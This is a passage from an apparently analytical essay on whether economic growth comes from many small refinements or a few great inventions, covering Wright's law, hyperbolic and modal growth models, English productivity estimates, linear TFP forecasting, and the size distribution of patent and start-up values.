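It is uncertain how much of the gain came from sharing, because the reports, the high-pressure engine and a boom in copper mining all arrived together. Trevithick's design may have given the engineers more to improve than Watt's did. The rapid gains ended around 1846, when Cornish practice reached what Nuvolari calls diminishing returns. That fits Mokyr's claim that refinement eventually runs out, although here it took 35 years.

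### Du Pont's rayon plants

The engine series covers only fuel, and saving fuel can raise other costs. Hollander (1965), in *The Sources of Increased Efficiency*, studied the full cost of making rayon, an artificial fibre, at several Du Pont plants. The company gave him thirty years of detailed cost records, much of its investment data, and access to managers and engineers who could explain them. He could therefore identify changes in the production process, estimate how much each type had saved, and separate those savings from the economies of running a larger plant. Technical change accounted for a very large share of the efficiency gain.

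Hollander then divided the technical changes into major and minor ones, depending on whether people skilled in the field would have considered them difficult or fairly easy to develop. At most of the plants, minor changes accounted for more than half of the savings from technical change.

This is some of the best evidence for the refinement view, because Hollander measured money saved rather than relying on people's memories of who invented what. But his categories describe how hard a change was to develop, and an easy change can save a lot, so the result doesn't show that the savings came in equal small amounts. It also doesn't cover the invention of rayon itself, which was complete before the plants opened.

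### Wright's law

Engineers have found that costs often fall in a regular way as production accumulates. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, reported that the labour cost of an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. Later researchers found the same pattern, at different rates, in many other products. Wright's law is

cost = a x^(−b)

where x is the number of units made so far, a is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), which is 0.80 if b is 0.32. If the first aeroplane costs $1 million, the second costs about $800,000 and the fourth about $640,000. The 1,024th, after ten doublings, costs about $110,000, a cut of 89%. The first doubling takes one extra aeroplane and the tenth takes 512, yet both cut the cost by the same percentage.

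Sahal pointed out that this gives steady progress over time if production grows exponentially. With b = 0.32, costs fall by about 7% a year if the total number made grows by 25% a year. Costs can fall by nine tenths this way without any single improvement being large.

In 1986 the economist John Muth explained the curve as the outcome of random search. Engineers try new methods and keep one only if it is cheaper than the current one. As the process improves, a random new idea is less likely to beat it, so each further improvement takes more attempts. If the number of attempts grows in line with production, costs can follow Wright's law.

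*Role of design complexity in technology improvement* (James McNerney and colleagues, 2011) extended this to machines with interacting parts. In its model, changing one part means changing the parts connected to it, and engineers keep the change only if the whole group becomes cheaper. Suppose each group has three parts, and the cost of every new part is drawn at random between zero and some maximum. Once the group's cost has halved, the chance that a new draw will beat it falls to (1/2)³, or one eighth, of what it was. The next halving therefore takes about eight times as many attempts. Since it takes three doublings of attempts to halve the cost, each doubling cuts it by about 21%, which is close to Wright's figure.

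In this simple case, b is 1/d, where d is the number of parts that must change together. With ten such parts, each doubling would cut costs by only 7%, while a part that engineers could change on its own would halve in cost. Parts that connect to many more others than the rest do can become bottlenecks, and progress then alternates between standstills and sudden gains. The same process of small trials can therefore produce either smooth or jumpy progress, depending on the design. The model sets no lower limit on cost, but a real product still needs materials and energy.

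In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond tested how well past cost trends predict future costs. They used time instead of cumulative production to predict cost, which gives much the same curve when production grows exponentially. For 53 technologies, they repeatedly took a few years of past data, projected the average rate of improvement forward, and compared the forecast with actual costs. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning it changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock that never wears off.

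In the simplest version of this model, the variance of the forecast error after t years is proportional to t + t²/m, where m is the number of yearly changes used to make the forecast. The first term comes from accumulated shocks and the second from misjudging the trend. With m = 5, the typical error after ten years is five times as large as after one. Farmer and Lafond found that actual errors grew roughly as their model predicted once they allowed for some correlation between successive shocks. The same formula fit very different technologies after they adjusted for how erratic each one was.

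Such trends are useful for forecasting, but the uncertainty is wide after a decade or two. Farmer and Lafond also left out technologies that showed no clear improvement, so their results apply to technologies already known to be improving.

Cost curves are weaker evidence about where the improvement comes from. Growing production may lower costs, but lower costs may also increase production, because lower prices raise sales. Large inventions can also occur without a visible jump in the curve. Korzekwa points out that progress in computer hardware remained remarkably smooth while the underlying technology changed completely several times.

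### Rivals and near substitutes

One objection is that refinements depend on the invention they refine, as with the electric motor. Those who credit most progress to small improvements reply that most inventions had rivals or close substitutes, and that engineers would have refined one of those if the famous invention had never appeared.

Korzekwa's examples offer some support for this. Two other methods of fixing nitrogen for fertiliser preceded the Haber process, and the second was more than twice as good as the first. Doctors had a "magic bullet" against bacterial infections before penicillin. Before the laser, engineers had used explosives to produce very intense flashes of light. When Watt was designing an engine that could turn machinery, James Pickard had already fitted a crank to a Newcomen engine, and some factories kept buying engines of that type after Watt's was available.

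Economists define a technology's social saving as the extra cost of producing the same output by the next best method. Robert Fogel, who pioneered this measure, calculated that replacing American railways with canals and roads in 1890 would have cost about 5% of GDP. Nick von Tunzelmann estimated that replacing all of Britain's stationary steam engines with water and wind power in 1800 would have cost 0.2% of national income.

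Bottomley (2024), in *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70*, disputes the low figures for steam. He compiled a list of stationary engines in Suffolk, a largely agricultural county, from newspapers, trade directories and manufacturers' registers. For 1870 he found 3,618 horsepower in industries where the official return recorded 1,792. He also found processes that only steam could power. A social saving calculation can't account for these, because it assumes that people would have produced the same output without the invention.

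Even on the older estimates, the value of having steam rose over time. Bottomley cites Crafts's estimates that its social saving was 0.02% of GDP for 1800–1830, 0.3% for 1830–1850 and 1.2% for 1850–1870. Better engines explain much of that rise, so one could credit it to refinement. But this answers the objection only if people could have improved the alternatives to steam equally far. That is plausible for a rival engine but much less so for water and wind, since better wheels and sails could not have created more rivers or made the wind blow on demand.

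## The view that growth is steady between rare changes of pace

Robin Hanson thinks small improvements make up most ordinary innovation, but doubts that they explain why growth is faster in some eras than in others. On Overcoming Bias, he credits those differences to "meta-innovation", or improvements in how people try new things and spread the ones that work. By his count, almost all meta-innovation came in four events: the start of natural selection, human culture, farming and industry. Each of the last three multiplied the growth rate by 60 or more. At other times the rate hardly changed, regardless of how much people invented.

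Hanson suspects that all four events helped good ideas spread, rather than helping people have them. Early humans became able to copy one another's useful habits. Farmers lived close enough together, and stayed in one place long enough, for trade and conquest to connect distant regions. Later, European experts used mathematics and Latin to share techniques over long distances, though Hanson is least sure about this explanation. Writing and electronic computing did not visibly change the growth rate when they arrived, so he thinks they were at most preconditions for a change. The great-inventions view would instead rank both among the most important advances.

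### Fitting the growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, estimated how fast the world economy grew in each mode. He started with the economist Brad De Long's series for world output over a million years, which was based mostly on population estimates because people lived near subsistence for most of that time. Hanson replaced the oldest figures, extended the series to two million years ago, and fitted curves to the resulting 54 data points.

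He treated each mode as an exponential curve and combined an old mode x with a new mode y using the formula

output = (x^c + y^c)^(1/c)

The economy switches to whichever mode is bigger, abruptly if c is large and very gradually if c is close to zero. The table gives his preferred fit, with the growth of animal brains added for comparison.

| Mode | Doubling time | Date it began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode |
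|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 times |

The fitted value of c is 2.4 for the change to farming, indicating a sharp change, and 0.094 for the change to industry, indicating a very slow one. Hanson explains the difference by arguing that farmers competed with foragers for land, while farming and industry helped each other. Better farming freed workers for factories, and factories improved farming.

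The industrial row does not match recent growth well. The fit implies that growth in 2020 should be the average of the farming and industrial rates, or about 5.5% a year, and still rising. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is only about 3.7% a year, according to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020). Hanson also tried adding four exponentials together. This fits nearly as well and gives a more realistic present doubling time of 15 years, but it needs an extra mode that begins in 1730 and has a doubling time of 58 years. The single jump to industry then becomes a 15-fold speed-up followed by a fourfold one. So the number of changes of pace in modern times depends on the formula used.

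The foraging row has a different problem because it depends heavily on two population estimates, about ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, checked the source of the second estimate and found that the source's own assumptions imply 9.65 million people. That is more than twice the roughly four million in his series for 10,000 BC, and would leave no growth to explain over most of the foraging era.

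### Acceleration without revolutions

Other researchers think growth has been speeding up all along, and that the agricultural and industrial revolutions need no separate explanation. They start from the equation

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

If world output Y follows the equation dY/dt = aY^(1+b), where a and b are constants, its growth rate is aY^b. When b is zero, the economy grows by the same percentage every year. When b is positive, the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger, which economists call hyperbolic growth.

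Roodman's preferred estimate of b is 0.55. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by 46%, so the next doubling takes 68% as long. If one doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes about 680 and the one after that about 470. Infinitely many doublings would fit into roughly 3,200 years. For most of that time growth would be too slow for anyone to notice. People living near the end would probably think that something revolutionary had just happened, even though growth had followed the same rule throughout.

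The economist Michael Kremer gave the best-known explanation for such a rule in 1993. Any number of people can use an idea at once, so a larger population produces more ideas for everyone. Better technology then feeds a larger population, which produces still more ideas. Kremer assumed that incomes stayed near subsistence for most of history, which let him use population as a measure of technology. His estimates of b were between about 1.0 and 1.2.

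The equation cannot hold forever, because output would become infinite at a definite date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues applied it to population and calculated that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Roodman's median date for infinite output is 2047. He takes this impossible result as a sign that the economy is less stable than it looks, and that output could still rise enormously, most plausibly through AI, or collapse.

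Hanson reports that his preferred model of growth modes fits past growth with an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola. But his model has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has at most three, so we should expect his to fit better.

Roodman's test is more careful because it adds random shocks that carry forward into later growth, so that an epidemic which delays one invention also delays everything that follows from it. When he fitted this model to output since 10,000 BC, most of the observed values fell near the middle of the range it predicted. When he then predicted each value using only the data before it, output in the first century of the Industrial Revolution was higher than predicted, and output since 1960 was lower. Neither miss was huge. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman estimates that, given the data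 up to 1700, output in 1820 had about a one in ten chance of being as high as it was. But independent shocks should not produce a run of high values followed by a run of low ones, so the pace probably changed in ways that the model leaves out.

A fairly natural explanation for the recent slowdown is that higher incomes stopped leading families to have more children. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by one of his colleagues, points out that if ideas get harder to find, even steady exponential growth requires an exponentially growing population. Growth accelerates only while extra output leads to extra people, so we should no longer expect acceleration. Roodman is not fully convinced that population explains steady growth. American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about 1.7%. But American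 firms also use ideas from abroad, so one country's population is a poor measure of how many people are looking for ideas.

### Whether the ancient data can decide

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel argues that the evidence from before modern times is too weak to show which of these accounts is right. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel is confident that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. He found almost no evidence that this speedup continued an older trend, and a one-off change fits the data at least as well.

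Growth rates are very sensitive to errors of this kind. Suppose historians believe that population tripled between AD 1 and 1500, a doubling time of about 950 years. If the true population in AD 1 was one and a half times their estimate, then population only doubled over the period, and the doubling time was 1,500 years. Errors of that size are quite possible. A climate-modelling database that Roodman uses lists the uncertainty in its population estimates as 75% in either direction for AD 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC.

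Roodman tried raising all his figures in proportion to their uncertainty, and then lowering them. His estimate of b stayed between 0.49 and 0.62. This is somewhat reassuring, but both tests shift all the old figures in the same direction, so they don't show what would happen if the figure for AD 1 were too low and the one for 1000 too high, which could create or remove an acceleration.

In the comments on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 may be useless. But he argued that growth still clearly accelerated after 1500, and that three separate exponentials fit this acceleration badly. He also thought people find the three-exponential story plausible mainly because they have heard of two revolutions, and that this is the same sort of guesswork Garfinkel rejects in the population figures. Roodman added that Garfinkel had mostly tested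 whether b equals 1, as Kremer found, although growth accelerates at any value above zero.

Both sides made some concessions. Roodman said that acceleration may well come in episodes, and Garfinkel's best guess, that premodern growth was messy with a rough upper limit, also differs from Hanson's view. In *A note on historical economic growth* on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky calls the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with acceleration. Garfinkel seems right that world data before about 1500 can't settle the question.

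### England before and during the Industrial Revolution

England has far better records. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated English productivity from 1250 onwards, mainly from real wages and population. When many people share a fixed amount of land, each extra worker adds less to output, so wages fall as population grows unless productivity rises. In its simplest form, their equation is

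log wage = constant + log productivity − α × log population

Here α measures how strongly a larger population pushes wages down. The economists used the Black Death to estimate it, because plague cut the population sharply for reasons that had little to do with wages. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s gives an α of 0.70. With that value, if population doubles and the real wage stays the same, productivity must have risen by 62%.

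Between 1300 and 1450, repeated plagues halved England's population and real wages rose substantially. The population then recovered and wages fell. By about 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, so productivity could hardly have grown in between. After that, wages and population began to rise together.

In their full model, Bouscasse and colleagues find no productivity growth before 1600, about 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800, and about 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860. At those rates, productivity rose by nearly 50% in the two centuries before 1800 and by 28% between 1810 and 1860. Growth began more than a century before Newcomen's first engine and well before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which some economists credit with making property secure enough for growth to start.

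These numbers make the Industrial Revolution look much less sudden, but the two changes of pace are not equally well established. The economists estimated the date of the early one but chose 1810 for the later one in advance. In the simplest version of their model, there is a 60% chance that the early change came before 1640 and a 73% chance that it came before 1680.

The size of the later change also depends on how the model treats land. The simplest version gives growth of 4% per decade before 1810 and 19% after. The full version lets land become less important as steam replaced the power of people and animals, who had to be fed from the land. Land rents rose only modestly after 1760 while labour and capital grew very fast, which suggests that land's importance fell quickly. Once the model allows for this, it attributes much less of the growth to productivity. But the shift away from land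 was itself partly a result of steam, so the 5% figure leaves out some of the effect of new technology and can't show that steam mattered little.

Bouscasse and colleagues find that English productivity nearly doubled between 1500 and 1850, whereas Gregory Clark, who supplied much of their data, calculated that it was no higher in the middle of the nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. The finding that it nearly doubled is easier to believe, because Robert Allen estimated that productivity in farming alone rose by 162% over the same period.

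The English figures are compatible with both accounts of world growth. Hanson claims only that each transition took less than one doubling time of the old mode, which for farming means about 900 years, so a change spread over three centuries still counts as abrupt. The important period for the hyperbolic account is before 1600. Kremer's population figures imply productivity growth of about 0.4% per decade between 1200 and 1500. The English estimate for the years before 1600 is zero, but its range of −1% to 2% is compatible with both stagnation and very slow growth.

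### A forecasting contest between straight lines and exponentials

The evidence is much better for the twentieth century, when the dispute is about what "steady" growth looks like. Philippon argues that TFP rises by equal amounts each year rather than equal percentages. He tests this by using American TFP from 1947 to 1983 to make two forecasts up to 2019. One extends the average percentage growth, and the other extends the average yearly gain in absolute terms.

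George's and Daniela's methods fit the years up to 1983 about equally well, so only their forecasts can show which is better. If TFP starts at 1 in 1947 and gains 0.0245 a year, it reaches about 1.88 in 1983. George would expect it to grow by the same percentage over the next 36 years, to about 3.5. Daniela would expect it to keep gaining 0.0245 a year and reach about 2.8, which is close to what happened.

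Philippon then repeated the exercise with forecasts made every year, using only the data available at the time. For the United States between 1890 and 2019, the exponential forecasts had a typical error about 25% larger than the linear ones ten years ahead and 44% larger twenty years ahead. The linear forecasts also did better in each of the 23 countries he examined. Taiwan's TFP grew about fivefold between 1955 and 2017, fast enough to clearly distinguish linear from exponential growth, and it followed a straight line.

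Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) ran a stricter version of this test in *Is Growth Additive?* (This is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board, not Charles Jones.) They started with a 90% probability that the exponential model was better, then updated it based on how well each model predicted TFP ten years ahead. American data up to 1960 hardly changed the odds. By the end of the century the linear model had nearly all the probability, apart from a short dip in the 2000s. It also produced smaller errors in all but one of the 23 countries. Solow had only data from 1909 to 1949 when he assumed exponential growth, and Jones and colleagues find that those data could not have given him reason to reject that assumption.

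This is strong evidence against constant percentage growth in TFP since the war. It is weaker evidence that growth is exactly linear, because Jones and colleagues acknowledge they could not rule out a curve that bends upwards slightly. The result for China is ambiguous. Linear TFP growth doesn't make incomes grow linearly, because firms buy more capital as TFP rises. Output per worker therefore rises by a larger amount each year, although its percentage growth still slows.

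The two models give very different estimates of how much a major invention is worth. Philippon considers what would have happened if the American productivity boom of the 1930s had come twenty years earlier. Under exponential growth, the head start would compound and output per worker today would be about twice as high, while under linear growth GDP would be only about 15% higher. He finds the first result implausible, which seems right.

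### Philippon's breaks and what caused them

A single straight line does not fit longer periods. The American line for the years before 1933 would reach zero TFP in 1831 if extended backwards. Philippon therefore lets the yearly gain change at a few dates. Britain has no TFP series for the early centuries, so he estimates one from income per person. In the table, TFP equals 1 in 1890 for both countries.

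| Break | Yearly gain before | Yearly gain after | New gain as a share of TFP at the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1650–1700 | none | 0.0014 | 0.35% |
| Britain, about 1830 | 0.0014 | 0.0058 | 0.82% |
| United States, about 1930 | 0.017 | 0.057 | 3.26% |

The yearly gain rose about fourfold at the second break and more than threefold at the third. These increases are small compared with Hanson's, and all of them fall within his single transition from farming to industry. The early break is also fairly close to the one Bouscasse and colleagues found using wages.

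Philippon connects the breaks to general purpose technologies. The case is strongest for the American break, which came as firms were putting electricity and the internal combustion engine to use on a large scale, but even there the dates don't match well. His best estimate for the break is 1933, though anything from the late 1920s to the start of the Second World War is possible. The surge in manufacturing that David and Wright attribute to electrification ran from 1919 to 1929 and was fading by the 1930s. Philippon can point to later inventions that depended on electricity or engines, such as television and better aircraft, but this weakens the link between one technology and one date.

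No obvious technology explains the early British break. Philippon suggests that people may have been working longer hours, for instance by spinning and weaving at home, which would raise income per person without raising productivity. This could explain his own series, but not the wage-based series of Bouscasse and colleagues, who use daily wages and assume that labour grew in line with population. If people were working more days, there was more labour on the same land, and productivity must have grown faster than they estimate. Something did raise English productivity in the seventeenth century. Printing, literacy and overseas trade are all candidates, but only printing looks much like a general-purpose technology, and it had reached England more than a century earlier.

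Computers raise the opposite problem, because they are a GPT without a matching break. *Is growth linear, not exponential?*, a Roots of Progress commentary on Philippon's paper, asks why computers have not changed the trend and whether their effect is still to come. Since the 1650 break also lacks a matching GPT, the match between GPTs and breaks depends mostly on two cases, 1830 and 1930.

A more basic objection is that, with enough breaks, straight lines can fit any curve, including an exponential. This would be a serious problem if Philippon's linear model needed a new break every decade or two, but it needs none for the American data since 1933. When Jones and colleagues gave both models two breaks, at whatever dates fitted best, the linear model still forecast better. It also forecast better when they allowed it one break and the exponential model two. Even with two breaks allowed, the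 linear model showed only one clear change, in the 1930s.

The objection has more force for Britain. Philippon found the British breaks by looking back over the whole series, and the two models forecast about equally well before 1914. That is what one would expect when growth is slow. Jones and colleagues give a rule of thumb for how long it takes to tell the curves apart:

years needed ≈ √(2nσ) / g

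Here g is the growth rate, σ is the noise in the data, and n is how many times larger than the noise the gap should be. With growth of 2%, noise of 1% and n of 2, the gap takes ten years to get that large. At early modern Britain's growth rate of 0.35%, it takes 57 years, or nearly 130 if the noise is 5%, which is probably still an underestimate for the seventeenth century. The British data support a change of pace, but they provide very little evidence about whether growth between the changes was linear.

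In Philippon's model, TFP grows linearly between breaks but roughly exponentially over several centuries. He proposes that each year there is a 0.5–1% chance of a break, and that the new yearly gain is then a random percentage of the level TFP has reached. A more productive economy therefore gets larger yearly gains after its next break.

The Roots of Progress objects that this still isn't enough, because output over the very long run seems to have grown faster than exponentially. The breaks would have to become larger or more frequent to produce such growth. The three known breaks did both, coming roughly 180 and then 100 years apart with a higher percentage each time, but three are too few to establish a trend. The model also doesn't explain what causes a break or determines its size. The growth-mode model doesn't fully explain this either. Hanson suggests that a new mode may become possible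 only once the economy reaches a certain size, but Roodman says he has yet to see a simple set of equations that produces growth in episodes.

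## How unequal innovations are in size

Economists need to know the sizes of individual innovations to tell an economy like Tinker, with thousands of small improvements, from one like Spread, with a single big one. They can't directly observe how much each innovation adds to productivity, so they have mostly studied how much money patents, drugs and start-ups make, and how often later patents cite earlier ones.

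### Pareto and lognormal distributions

The simplest heavy-tailed distribution takes its name from the economist Vilfredo Pareto:

share of innovations larger than x = (m/x)^α

Here m is the size of the smallest innovation and α is the tail exponent. If α is 1, half as many innovations exceed $2 million as exceed $1 million, and if α is 2, a quarter as many do. A smaller α therefore means very large innovations are more common.

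When α is above 1, it also determines how much of the total the largest innovations hold. Take the top fraction p. According to the formula, the smallest innovation in this group has size m × p^(−1/α). In a Pareto distribution, the average size above any threshold is always the same multiple of the threshold, so the group's average is p^(−1/α) times the overall average. Multiplying by p, the group's share of the number of innovations, gives its share of the total:

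share of the total = p^(1−1/α)

| Tail exponent α | Share held by the top 10% | Share held by the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 5% |
| 2 | 32% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 46% | 22% |
| 1.2 | 68% | 46% |

The formula fails when α is 1 or less, because the average is then infinite. The average of a sample never settles at a fixed value, since larger samples keep including innovations big enough to raise it. For α below 1, the largest innovation matters however many others there are, because the total of a large sample is on average only 1/(1−α) times its largest member. That is 3.3 times at α = 0.7 and twice at α = 0.5.

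When α is above 1, the largest innovation makes up a smaller share of the total as the number of innovations, N, grows. *Global fluctuations in physical systems* (2008) explains that the total grows in proportion to N, but the largest grows only as N^(1/α). At α = 1.5, the largest of a thousand innovations typically supplies about 4% of the total, and the largest of a million about 0.4%.

The main alternative is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of size follows a bell curve. It arises when many independent random factors multiply together. Lognormal sizes can be extremely unequal, but their average is always finite. *Pareto models for risk management* (2019) credits O'Brien with a theorem that the largest member's share of the total shrinks towards zero in large samples if and only if the average is finite. So if innovation sizes are lognormal, no single innovation can dominate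 once there are enough of them.

### What patents, drugs and start-ups earn

*Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation* (Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies, 2000) has the best collection of evidence, covering eight datasets. The table counts the older and newer drugs separately. Its last column gives the tail exponent for roughly the most valuable quarter of each sample.

| Sample | Number | Share of value held by the top 10% | Tail exponent |
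|---|---|---|---|
| German inventions patented in Germany | 772 | 88% | 0.87 |
| American inventions patented in Germany | 222 | 81–85% | 0.43 |
| Patents licensed by Harvard | 118 | 84% | 0.71 |
| Patents licensed by six universities | 350–466 a year | 92–93% | 0.61–0.65 |
| Start-ups, Venture Economics data | 383 | 62% | 0.97 |
| Start-ups, Horsley Keogh data | 670 | 59% | 0.90 |
| High-technology companies after going public | 110 | 62% | 0.82 |
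| Drugs introduced in the 1970s | 98 | 55% | 1.22 |
| Drugs introduced in 1980–1984 | 66 | 48% | 1.36 |

For the first two samples, the economists surveyed and interviewed the owners of patents applied for in 1977. They included only patents renewed until they expired in 1995, which cost the owners a total of 16,075 marks per patent. This leaves out patents that owners gave up early, most of which were probably worth little. The university figures are royalties, and the start-up figures are gains or losses on venture capital investments. The drug figures are profits estimated by applying the same profit margin to every drug's sales. If the best-selling drugs had higher margins, their profits were more concentrated than the table shows.

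Scherer and his colleagues calculated what an investor would have had at the end of 1995 after putting $1,000 into each of the 110 companies that went public. The investments would have grown to $534,580. Three of them, Adobe, Concord Computing and Amgen, would have supplied $207,675, or 39%. Without those three, the investor would have done much worse than the NASDAQ index, which would have turned the same money into $501,908.

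Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, conclude that governments shouldn't judge a research programme by its number of failures. They also warn that even a large portfolio of projects does not average out the risk, because its overall return depends so much on whether it includes one of the few big successes.

### Why the shape of the tail is hard to settle

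In *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions*, Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel (1997) compared several distributions using the 1977 patents and found that the lognormal fitted better than the Pareto, even though most of the exponents in the table are below 1, which seems to favour a Pareto tail with an infinite average. *Apportioning value in patent portfolio license and sale agreements* reports that Mark Schankerman, using renewal records for nearly all patents applied for in France between 1969 and 1982, also found that the lognormal fitted best in all four fields he examined.

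Silverberg and Verspagen (2004), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, agree that the distributions look lognormal overall, but argue that the largest values follow a Pareto tail. For most of their datasets they estimated the tail's exponent, α, with the Hill estimator, which uses only values above a cut-off. It takes the natural logarithm of each value divided by the cut-off, averages these logarithms, and divides 1 by the average. Suppose the five most valuable patents in a sample are worth $12 million, $5 million, $3 million, $2 million and $1 million. With the fifth as the cut-off, the average logarithm for the other four is 1.47, so α is 0.68. Silverberg and Verspagen chose their cut-offs by a statistical rule and found exponents of around 0.7 for financial returns.

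The estimated exponent depends heavily on how many of the drugs are included in the fit. Scherer and colleagues get about 0.4 when they fit all the drugs and 1.2–1.4 when they fit only the most valuable. *Nurturing Breakthroughs* (Sornette 2007) puts the exponent near 2/3, using the same two studies by Henry Grabowski and John Vernon that supplied the drug figures in the table. That is probably too low, because an exponent of 2/3 across the whole sample would give the top ten of 98 drugs roughly four fifths of the value, well above the 55% they actually held. The higher estimates are also imprecise. The figure of 1.36 for the newer drugs is based on only 17 values, and Sornette and Zajdenweber's *Economic returns of research*, in its work on film revenues, puts the error in an exponent estimated from 20 values at about 25%.

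Part of a lognormal looks very much like a Pareto tail. When the top 10% of a lognormal hold 88% of the value, as with the German patents, the tail steepens slowly. It falls as fast as a Pareto with α = 0.7 near the boundary of the top 10%, α = 1.1 at the top 1%, and α = 2 at the top one in a million. A sample of only a few hundred patents would mostly cover the first part of this range, so we would expect exponents just below 1 under either theory.

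Researchers could also make the opposite mistake and take a true Pareto distribution for a lognormal one if inventions have affected one another's value. Scherer and colleagues drew 200 values from a Pareto distribution with α = 0.5, then let neighbouring patents randomly raise or lower one another's value, as complementary or competing inventions might. The result curved much as the real data do.

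The lognormal and Pareto distributions give fairly similar results for a thousand patents but very different results for a million. With the lognormal above, the most valuable of a thousand patents would typically supply about 14% of the total value, and the most valuable of a million less than 1%. With a Pareto exponent of 0.87, the figure measured for the German patents, the most valuable would supply roughly a fifth in both cases. An economy produces far more than a thousand innovations, so losing the best one would hardly matter under the lognormal but would be a disaster under the Pareto. The exponent also determines the predictions of some search models of growth.

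The exponent can't stay below 1 for ever-larger innovations, since no innovation can be worth more than everything people produce, so the tail must become thinner at some size. It is unclear whether this happens among innovations of ordinary commercial size or only among those on the scale of electricity, and samples of a few hundred patents contain nothing that large.

### Large rewards without large differences

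A large reward does not prove that an innovation was large, because chance can produce very unequal rewards from identical starting points. To show this, Scherer and colleagues also simulated 100 companies, each worth $1,000 at first. Every month each company's value changed by a random percentage, averaging 1.03% with a standard deviation of 18.6 percentage points, matching the variation in the real companies' shares. The top ten held 31% of the total value after two years and 67% after ten. The corresponding figure for the real companies was 62%.

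Project failures alone don't seem to explain most of the inequality in profits from innovation. Edwin Mansfield and his students found that 57% of industrial research projects met their technical goals, 65% of those reached the market, and 74% of those earned an adequate return. When Scherer and colleagues simulated projects that faced only these three hurdles, the top 10% made just 24% of the profits. The rest of the inequality may come from other sources, such as differences in how products do once they are on sale.

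This somewhat weakens the case for great inventions. A company's value in 1995 reflects its marketing, its later products and many improvements to the original one, so a hundredfold difference in reward doesn't require a hundredfold difference between the original ideas. Still, chance may not fully explain the differences between single inventions. Scherer and colleagues built a more realistic model of firms racing to develop a product, with random delays, imitation and obsolescence. When the available profits were spread evenly between $100 and $1,000 a year, the top 10% of innovations never earned more than 27% of the total. When the available profits were themselves very unequal, that share rose as high as 55%, which is close to the figure for drugs but far below the figures for patents. So some opportunities are probably much bigger than others from the start.

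### Breakthrough patents since 1840

Money values are available for only a few recent samples. *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2020) instead uses the text of more than nine million American patents granted since 1840. It counts a patent as important if it differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones.

They first compare the words in each pair of patents and give the pair a similarity score between 0 and 1. Rare words count for more than common ones. The usual way to do this would be to count how many patents contain a word over the whole period, but that would penalise inventors whose vocabulary caught on. Nikola Tesla's 1888 motor patent was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current", which later appeared in tens of thousands of others. Kelly and colleagues therefore judge how rare a word is using only patents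 granted before the earlier of the two. They then calculate

importance = similarity to patents of the next 10 years / similarity to patents of the previous 5 years

Elias Howe's 1846 sewing machine patent, for example, closely resembled none of the patents from the previous five years but sixteen from the next five, all for improvements to sewing machines. Finally, Kelly and colleagues subtract the average for each year, to allow for changes in language, and call the top 10% of patents breakthroughs.

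As a check, they collected about 250 famous patents from lists of major inventions. On average, the text measure ranked these above 74% of all patents for importance, compared with 54% when ranked by citations. Citations do almost as well once they are corrected for the year of the patent. The text measure also ranks some famous patents far too low, placing pasteurisation and Morse code in the bottom 20%.

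The number of breakthroughs per person rose in three waves. The first, from 1870 to 1880, included the telephone and electric lighting. The second, from 1920 to 1935, came largely from chemicals and plastics, and the third, from 1985 onwards, from computing, genetics and telecommunications. These breakthroughs make up 10% of nine million patents, or about 900,000, so most are far less important than the steam engine. The waves therefore show that moderately important patents cluster, which seems to fit Schumpeter's expectation about innovations, but they are little evidence of whether a handful of inventions outweighs the rest. The third wave may also partly reflect patenting habits. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that when a field such as software starts to patent more, its earlier patents resemble more later ones and so look more influential.

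Productivity tends to grow faster after breakthroughs become more common. Since the Second World War, a rise of one standard deviation in the index has been followed by TFP growth about 0.5 percentage points a year higher over the next ten years. For 1889–1957, the corresponding figure for output per hour is 1.5–2 points. The online appendix to *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* reports 1–1.2 points a year over five years in a comparison of 86 manufacturing industries since 1987. It also reports no significant link between the index and earlier productivity growth, which makes it less likely that industries simply patent more after doing well. An earlier version by Kelly and colleagues (2018), which counted only the top 5% of patents as breakthroughs, gave an industry estimate nearly twice as large.

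These results are hard to treat as predictions because a patent's importance is judged by what inventors patent over the following ten years, which is also when the economists measure productivity. If an industry booms for some other reason and its firms file many similar patents, the patents from just before the boom will look like breakthroughs. The results show that important patents and productivity growth go together, but they are weaker evidence that the patents caused the growth.

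The waves only partly match the growth record. The second wave overlaps with the surge in American manufacturing and with Philippon's break around 1933. The third falls mostly within the years of slow growth Gordon describes, although some of its effects may have come after 2010, when the data end.

### From the value of a patent to its share of growth

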